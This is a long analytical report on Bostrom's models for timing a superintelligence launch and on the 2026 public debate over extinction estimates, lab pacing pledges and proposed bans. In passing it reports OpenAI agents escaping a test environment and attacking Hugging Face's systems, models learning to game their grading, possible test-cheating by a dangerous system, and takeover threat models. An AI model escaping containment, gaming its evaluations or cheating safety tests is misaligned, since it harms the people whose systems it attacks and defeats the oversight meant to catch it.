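Waiting is pointless if research achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if research is very fast. Long waits make sense when the risk starts high and falls slowly. The top row also shows that Bostrom is close to his opponents in one respect. If nobody knows how to lower the risk, his model implies that nobody should launch at a 99% risk, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, but that launching at once is better at 95%. Nobody can estimate the danger precisely enough to tell those two figures apart.

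The waits in the table are too short, because Bostrom overestimates how many people would die during them. He sets the yearly chance of dying at 2.5%, the constant rate that gives an average of 40 more years of life. At that rate, about 200 million people would die each year, more than three times the yearly total implied by the 170,000 deaths a day he cites. Most people are young enough that their deaths would come late in those 40 years. The actual rate is about 0.75% a year, and it would rise slowly as the people now alive grew older. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, someone facing a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year should wait about ten years instead of eight months, and launch at a risk of about 7% instead of 19%.

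### What moves the date

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The next table shows each one for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The last column, calculated from his formulas, gives the highest risk worth taking if safety research made no progress.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Wait from 20% | From 50% | From 95% | Limit without progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 97% |
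| Each year counts 3% less than the one before | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years | 44% |
| Life after a successful launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 12.8 years | 72% |
| Extra years matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years | 61% |

Discounting future years makes the biggest difference to the limit on acceptable risk. At 3% a year, a year of life 23 years from now counts half as much as one now, and a year two centuries away counts for almost nothing. Living 1,400 more years is then worth about 33 years at full value, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life. The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the year 3000 as much as the next one. Hardly anyone lives that way, though some philosophers think people should.

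A better life after the launch is a reason to hurry. If the risk started at 50% and life after the launch were ten times as good as life now, the wait would drop to about four years. But even an infinitely good life would not justify an immediate launch if the risk were above 34% and falling by a tenth a year, because a short wait would improve people's chance of reaching it.

The last row allows for risk aversion. Bostrom observes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling the rest of their life and dying on the spot. He uses a γ of 0.26, from studies of how people value length of life, far below the values of 1 to 3 that Charles Jones used for money. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin toss but accept the same gamble with a 40% chance of death. Most people would surely want better odds, which suggests that the true γ is higher and the limit lower than 61%.

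### The old, the sick and the poor

These results are averages, and Bostrom acknowledges that the best date differs from person to person. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying each year, so if the AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth a year, going ahead at once is best for her under his formula. A 25-year-old has about a 0.1% chance of dying each year. Even though that chance will rise as she ages, it is best for her to wait about 17 years, until the AI risk is near 3%.

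Some moral theories give extra weight to helping people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds, and people with hard lives have less to lose and more to gain. He finds that the poor have fewer years left on average than the rich, even though poor countries have younger populations.

On a contrary view, someone who has lived to about seventy has had a full life, and cutting short a life that has barely begun is worse, so the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come much later. Bostrom replies that a long life seems complete only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, all of which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for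 excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to live, but it doesn't show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

The argument about poverty also depends on poor people getting the treatment. In Bostrom's models, every survivor gets the same long life, and he leaves to others the question of who would benefit most.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects safety research to advance quickly once a system capable of superintelligence exists, and then soon to slow. Until then, researchers have to study weaker systems. Afterward, they can examine the system itself and even use it to help with the work.

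In one of his scenarios, the system is five years away, and research cuts the risk by 5% a year until then. Once the system arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. Those 16 months cut the risk roughly in half. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to pause for about nine months before putting the system into general use.

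Under Bostrom's model, if developers could also skip the five years, they should do so and then pause for 16 months. They would launch about four and a half years sooner, at a risk of 10.5% instead of 9.4%. More than 3% of the people now alive would die in four and a half years, so by his criteria the added risk is worth taking even with realistic death rates. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then be ready to slow down.

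Bostrom's model also lets developers test the system during the pause. The tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. They still help, because developers can wait longer after a failure and launch sooner after a pass. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. This assumes that a dangerous system does not cheat in its tests and that its developers would act on a bad result.

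The harder problem is who would carry out the pause. Bostrom prefers one in which the leading company uses up its own lead, because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, and many of his scenarios call for a pause of more than a year. Companies that had raced to reach the point of pausing would have even less time to spare. The pause he recommends would therefore usually require rivals to agree to it or a government to impose it.

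Bostrom has many worries about such pauses. A pause that came too early might look pointless and discredit a later, necessary one. AI work might move to less scrupulous countries, or to the military if the rules exempted it. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI would leap ahead when it ended. A worldwide ban might require a surveillance system that outlasted its purpose, and the ban itself might become permanent. He compares the danger of a permanent ban to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. If the people in charge were always healthy and middle-aged, each new group might have good personal reasons to wait another few decades.

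Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities for them, though his paper gives numbers for nearly everything else. A limited deal that he describes would avoid several of them. The United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that their biggest data centres stood idle. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something close to this.

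### Would anyone live for 1,400 years?

All of this depends on the hope that superintelligence would stop people ageing, not just cure their diseases. For people to live 1,400 years, medicine would have to give 90-year-olds the resilience of 20-year-olds and maintain it. The longest recorded life is that of Jeanne Calment of France, who died in 1997 at 122. Rapamycin, one of the most reliable drugs for extending the lives of mice, lengthens them by about a quarter at most.

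AI is beginning to contribute to medicine. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave rentosertib, a drug it had found with AI, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the company described this as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug could matter a great deal to people with a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. But it targets only that illness, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three or four years even if the trial goes well.

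Those years of testing are a bigger obstacle to Bostrom's hopes than any lack of ideas. Even with a superintelligence, people would have to wait a century to find out whether a treatment keeps 50-year-olds healthy until 150, or else trust a prediction. Bostrom accepts that clinical trials would slow the benefits of AI just short of superintelligence, but in his models the death rate drops to its new level on the day of the launch.

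Suppose the survivors of a launch have only a one-in-ten chance of getting 1,400 years, and otherwise gain 20. If every year counts equally, the highest risk worth taking is still 79%, because the small chance of an enormous lifespan outweighs everything else in the sum. With a discount rate of 3%, it is 19%, just below Elon Musk's figure. If the long lives are instead certain but begin 20 years after the launch, the limit at the same discount rate drops from 44% to 21%. These are still large risks, and Jones also found that longer life could justify a risk of more than one in four. But both limits are far below 97%, and both come from comparing launching now with never launching, so anyone who can wait for better odds should accept less risk.

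A treatment for ageing might also arrive without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would be a strong reason for delay. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years, since most of them would live to see the launch. In one scenario, cutting the death rate almost to zero lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the risk starts at 50%, and from 6.3 to 18 years if it starts at 80%. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. Commenters on LessWrong, the web forum where he posted the paper, considered this a serious gap, since a society that wanted longer lives could spend far more on anti-ageing research. He replied that longevity medicine had so far progressed slowly.

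### The generations he left out

In 2003 Bostrom had argued almost the reverse. He wrote in *Astronomical Waste* that although each year of delay in settling the galaxy loses an immense number of possible lives, reducing the risk of extinction matters more because galaxies last for billions of years. He calculated that lowering the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the method in his 2026 paper, lowering a 20% risk by one point is worth a delay of about six months, or less than two years at the real death rate.

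The two papers are compatible because the first counts everyone who might ever live and the second counts only people already alive. Bostrom noted in the older one that people who care only about the living have more reason to want speed. Still, the papers' answers differ by a factor of several million, which shows how much the choice of whom to count matters. Bostrom had planned to cover the impersonal view in the new paper too, but he put it off to future work "which might never get done".

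Häggström calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because if critics call the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can attribute them to the person-affecting view and not to himself. Häggström thinks a writer is responsible for what he chooses to publish first, especially if disaster might come before the sequel. Bostrom replied on the forum that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the one he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other views, like a party in a parliament, and that it helps to work out separately what each view implies. He also pointed out that governments give very little thought to people who will live thousands of years from now.

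Philosophers often work this way, and the method is sound as long as someone also examines what the argument leaves out. A commenter tried to show what happens when nobody does, by applying the paper's reasoning to earlier generations. Under that reasoning, an alchemist who believed his elixir had a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing them all should have poured it into the wells, because the people he would have kept from existing, including everyone now alive, would not have counted.

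Even modest concern for later generations changes the results. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who might come after them. In Bostrom's first timing model, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, selfish people would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. People willing to make the sacrifice could wait almost 20 years and launch at a risk of about 6%.

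### What people want besides a longer life

Most people alive today do have some such concern. A commenter complained that the paper measures their interests in years of life and leaves out other things they want, such as happy children, a world they can understand and the survival of humanity. Bostrom pointed to the paper's section on caring for others, where he argues that the effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of the young, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. He also thought AI could help people understand the world.

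The reply about families is reasonable, but no opposing wish offsets the wish for humanity to survive. Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in the analysis he had set aside. Häggström suspects that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would refuse even 1% and find the question bizarre. He may be right, though a hospice patient might answer differently. Häggström grants that average people could be confused about what they want, but he doesn't think this justifies taking a 95% risk on their behalf.

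### The uses of a 97% figure

The same commenter predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration and forget its assumptions. Bostrom called this "plausible" and said he had never been good at keeping to a message. In his introduction to the forum version, he had advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers". He later stressed that he does not call a 97% risk acceptable. The figure is the level of risk below which launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions.

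Bostrom's own wording is not always so careful. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on his website says it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version says only that this "becomes plausible". In both versions, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only for someone who ignores future generations.

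Bostrom explains in a footnote that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of people who die. By his formula, it would therefore be worth building a superintelligence that was certain to kill 97 of every 100 people, picked at random, and give the other three 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, more than the 40 expected without superintelligence. When a commenter raised this, Bostrom answered that going out and killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that such a lottery would leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives.

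The first answer creates a problem for Bostrom. If killing is worse than letting people die, then a company that builds a machine with a 20% chance of killing everyone is more blameworthy than a government that delays a cure. The paper adds up years of life regardless of how people lose them, so it can't account for that difference. The second answer works against the lottery but also implies that total extinction is fairer than a disaster with survivors. Anyone who gives any weight to future generations would prefer that some people survive.

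### The patient's signature

Häggström is angriest that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", which he thinks suggests "a shockingly elitist mindset". He thinks it is reasonable to ask for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares, and he fears it will encourage Dario Amodei in particular.

The surgical analogy makes the omission stand out, because surgeons need their patients' permission. Bostrom replied on the forum that the patient presumably does make the final decision, and that analysing the trade-offs for her is helpful no matter who decides. He added that the decision about AI will probably not be made through the most legitimate process, so the practical question is how people might nudge that process. Bostrom can fairly separate what would be good for people from who should choose it, and a voter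 deciding about superintelligence could learn a lot from his tables.

But the separation is easier in a hospital. A patient who refuses a bypass doesn't change anyone else's odds, and if another patient dies in surgery, the surgeons may learn something that saves the next one. Superintelligence would arrive for everyone at the same time. Bostrom's formulas can give a best date for each person, such as immediately for an 80-year-old and in 17 years for a 25-year-old, but they don't determine which date to use for everyone.

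## September to December 2026: the estimates reach the wider public

Bostrom's readers already knew that AI researchers estimate the probability of human extinction, but millions of other people first learned of it in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". Within two days the post had more than 150 million views, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026).

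Coxon said OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but thought no rival would be as responsible, and so they were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He thought the safety work at both companies was too weak for the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He also didn't think private companies should decide alone whether to develop such AI.

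Evan Hubinger answered within a day that Coxon was correct. He gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and said Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means making it reliably do what people intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years", and that more senior employees were more worried. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* printed all three statements. Marks, who said he was speaking only for himself, also said the companies carried on because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors. None of the three said that AI's benefits were worth the risk.

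Little of this was new. Fortune (2026) counted at least four times since 2023 that more senior people had said much the same. But over the summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Forlini thought this had given people a concrete example of AI going wrong, when many already resented data centres and feared for their jobs.

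### The same 10% inside and outside a laboratory

Axios explained that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

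The insiders have a point that Hubinger was reporting a personal judgment, whereas Boeing could base its estimate on crash records and tests of parts. But a guess is as likely to be too low as too high, so somebody who must decide today whether to launch has to treat a 10% risk as 10%.

The source of the number does matter when deciding whether to wait. If the danger were like the roll of a ten-sided die, nothing anyone learned beforehand could change the odds, and waiting would be useless. Suppose instead that today's alignment methods either work or fail completely, and that researchers see a 10% chance that they fail. Launching now would carry the same 10% risk, but research that revealed which was true could remove almost all of it, because developers would launch only if the methods worked. Researchers who say that their 10% mostly expresses ignorance have therefore given a good reason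 to slow down and find out.

### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using extinction estimates to exaggerate the power of their products and raise their valuations, since an AI that could kill everyone could presumably also do a great deal of paid work. They also accused the companies of inviting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. The timing looked suspicious too, because Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for an initial public offering, which it hoped to hold as early as mid-October.

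This theory fits Coxon poorly. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees must stay six months to keep their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios' *Scoop*. He still owns part of OpenAI, and could profit if alarm about AI raises the value of AI companies in general. But it would be odd to give up shares in one company and try to raise the value of another by calling it irresponsible.

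Hubinger and Marks gave up nothing, so their sincerity needs other evidence. Joe Benton reported to Hubinger until leaving Anthropic's safety team in late August. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he writes that Hubinger means what he says and has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone made money from language models. A former colleague may be biased, but the dates are easy to check. The fear also predates the companies. Altman called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence before he co-founded OpenAI, and many of the researchers behind the 5% median in the 2023 survey had no AI company to promote.

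A company's fear of AI can be sincere and still help its business. Both companies had to disclose risks to investors before selling shares, and Anthropic's prospectus acknowledged existential ones, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. That passage is weak evidence of what the executives believe, because lawyers list every danger they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits. The shares went on sale at $83. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that they dipped below that price in late November, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. One morning's trading proves little, but so far the warnings do not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. This is a reason to judge the company by what it gives up, but it does not show whether its researchers are telling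 the truth.

Forlini complained instead that Coxon had named no project to shut down and no law to pass, and had published no documents. She quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said he was not blowing the whistle on either company. They were right that he offered the public little to act on. But Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, though he feared it would have to later, so he may have had no misconduct to document. A company can obey every existing rule and still run a 10% risk of killing everyone, because no rule limits that risk.

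### Newport's reading: a confession

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University who writes about technology and work, took the posts as an admission of guilt. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he wrote that representatives of an American company had said that they were building what they believed to be "a weapon of mass destruction" and that they had "no interest in stopping".

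They had not declared that. Marks had explained why companies feel unable to stop, and by then more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs had signed the July letter asking for tools to slow down.

Newport does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks their abilities are too uneven. So in his view, the researchers are admitting to risking a catastrophe they can't cause. His anger still makes sense, because it is deeply wrong to do something you believe could kill many people, even if you turn out to be mistaken about the danger.

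Newport thinks the real danger comes from a narrow kind of AI agent. An agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and then carries it out, and most agents are harmless tools for writing code. He believes the agents involved in the summer's attacks had hacking tools, models without their usual refusals and few checks on their actions, and ran for long periods without supervision, under instructions never to give up. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI could stop building such agents while giving up almost nothing. He suspects the companies continue because many of their leaders and staff have a quasi-religious hope that superintelligence will heal the world.

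This usefully corrects talk of "AI" as one thing, and the companies could certainly have contained their tests better. But testers remove a model's safeguards on purpose, to learn what a criminal could do with the model after removing them. Without such tests, the companies would be selling models whose worst abilities nobody had measured. It is also hard to remove only the dangerous qualities, because an agent that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle is more useful to honest programmers and hackers alike.

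### Should people who believe this stay?

Coxon ended by asking other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or take the moment "to call for different conditions". Benton said they were trapped, because less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped, and they might take part in enormous harm if they continued. He chose to join METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. He thought that even holding progress to its current pace could be a win. But companies that agreed to restrain themselves would risk breaking antitrust law, and he doubted that the public would demand restraint while it could not see inside the companies.

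Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, went further on 8 October. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked researchers at the leading laboratories to resign. He admitted that for years he had believed whatever he needed to in order to continue the work he loved. He granted that there were "real reasons to continue", chiefly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also encouraged those who left to join LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. It had more than $200 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, but he wrote that it lacked time "and people like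 you".

Whether a researcher should take his advice depends a good deal on what she does. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his leaving could only slow the race, though very slightly. Hubinger's team looks for ways models go wrong, and without it Anthropic might build the same models with less understanding of them. Bengio worries that such work also keeps the race going. If a safety team halves the risk of each new model, but its reassurance lets the company release twice as many, the total risk stays about the same.

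If everyone who put the risk above 10% resigned, people who put it near zero would make all the decisions. This seems to be the best argument for staying, though it is much stronger for someone who can hold back a release than for a junior researcher who cannot. Anyone who stays for this reason should decide beforehand what they would refuse to do. Otherwise they may find each new model only a little more worrying than the last and never refuse.

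Amodei has inadvertently given AI company employees an argument for resigning publicly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. If a handful of job applicants can influence a company, several hundred employees who threatened to leave unless it met a demand could influence it more. A researcher who resigns quietly and is replaced within a month has probably achieved very little.

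### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

By contrast, Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment research, joined the board of the company's controlling nonprofit on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. He also joined the nonprofit's safety and security committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

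Christiano had long expected that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reported. If developers built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, in which case "most people could die".

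In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worried that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. In 2023 he had put the chance of a takeover at about 20%. He gave no figure this time, so it is hard to say how far his estimate has risen, but he now described a much nearer danger.

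He took the job to reduce this risk, so his appointment does not show that he accepts it. As a director of the body that controls OpenAI, he may be able to do more about the risk than he could as another outside critic. But OpenAI can benefit from his reputation whether or not it takes his advice. The appointment will have been worth that if the committee at some point stops OpenAI from doing something it badly wants to do.

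### The companies offer to slow down

In January Amodei had called stopping AI or slowing it substantially "fundamentally untenable". By the weekend after Coxon's resignation he had changed his mind about the pace. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). One reason he gave was that progress had sped up so much since the summer. He still expected AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He argued that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast was reckless.

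Altman and Musk welcomed the essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the danger worse but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race. A leading company has less to lose from a common speed limit than one trying to catch up, so Amodei's proposal would have been a greater sacrifice if his company had been behind.

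On 30 November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He also committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and he wanted a law requiring every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster.

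Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time such measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives these median results.

| Measure | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
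|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week pause in pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Fewer than half a million people die in that time, so if the benefits are delayed equally, the pause would be worthwhile on the person-affecting view even if it cut a 25% risk by only 0.005 percentage points. The pause will matter mainly if Anthropic learns something from it.

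Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met, and stopping would cost its shareholders a great deal. The Next Web noted that in February the company had abandoned a safety commitment it had made independently of its rivals.

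### "We would rather never build superintelligence"

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it and surrender humanity's control over its future. They proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before exceeding each limit.

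Altman and Brockman still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", and argued that without shared rules, careful companies would fall behind. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, joked that the news might have come from the satirical newspaper The Onion, and sarcastically wished there were someone who could do something about it. This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI says it did pause the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment.

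Their sentence about never building superintelligence compares two certain outcomes, a world without superintelligence and a world in which people have lost control to it, so it sets no limit on risk. Almost everyone except successionists would prefer the first. OpenAI has to choose between holding back and building something that might escape control, so it needs to know how large a chance of losing control is too large. A driver can sincerely say that he would rather never drive again than kill a child, and then drive to work because he thinks the chance is tiny. Somebody who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing control and somebody who would accept a 30% risk could both sign the sentence.

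No safeguard is perfect, so whoever decides that a company has "enough" of them is accepting whatever risk remains. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Altman and Brockman did write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This partly answers the complaint that nobody was asked, although they named no procedure for asking.

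Amodei is hardly more precise. He rejects the picture of AI as "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, since people can change the odds by building it carefully, and he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Even if it is true, "very small" could mean one in a hundred or one in a billion, and all Amodei had said before was that 25% was too high. Bengio's letter contains a much stricter standard, that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable", though he may have been summing up what he, Altman and Amodei had each told the UN Security Council in September. Taken literally, the standard would also forbid LawZero's AI, because nobody can prove that a powerful system carries no risk.

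Limiting capability without relying on p(doom) has some merit. Researchers disagree widely about the probability of extinction, but they might agree more easily on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, and OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on that. Governments set speed limits without asking drivers how likely they are to crash, but they can do so sensibly because they know roughly how many people die at each speed.

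### Kaplan on how to measure a limit

A limit also needs a unit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model gives every possible next word a probability. A perplexity of ten means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a better model has a lower score. Pachocki published OpenAI's own scores. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed this as a real sacrifice by the company, because the scores show competitors how its models compare with their own.

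Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the equivalent figures for Anthropic and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw serious drawbacks in using this one, perplexity, as a limit. It describes a model after pretraining, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well. Much of a model's capability comes from that second stage. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one had since been trained for months to break into computers.

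Kaplan also thought that companies could easily game the measure, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards models for high scores, which is the part of training that worries Christiano most, so a badly chosen limit could steer companies towards the danger he described in Toronto. Kaplan's objections are good, but they concern how to measure capability. Even if he and Pachocki agreed on a perfect measure, they would still have to decide how much risk to allow.

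### What politicians proposed

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department to oversee the field. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) attacked the bill for covering systems that people already use. By November, Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This is surprisingly close to the position of Amodei, who thinks it would be dangerous for AI to build its own successors without human involvement and wants a legal speed limit to prevent it. In early December, Newsweek reported, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again demanded a pause and a ban, but Congress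 has not passed the bill.

An American ban would not bind China, and governments elsewhere sought broader commitments. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of AI safety, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 November, the same day as Altman's and Amodei's essays, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

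Burnham's principle has the same gap as Altman's, since a government can promise that people will always keep control only if it knows how to ensure it. The independent checks may be the most useful part of his plan, because inspectors would need a standard, and to write one, governments would have to decide how much risk a company may leave in place. Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Burnham wants to agree on international principles before he introduces a British AI law. British companies may therefore wait some time to learn the standard.
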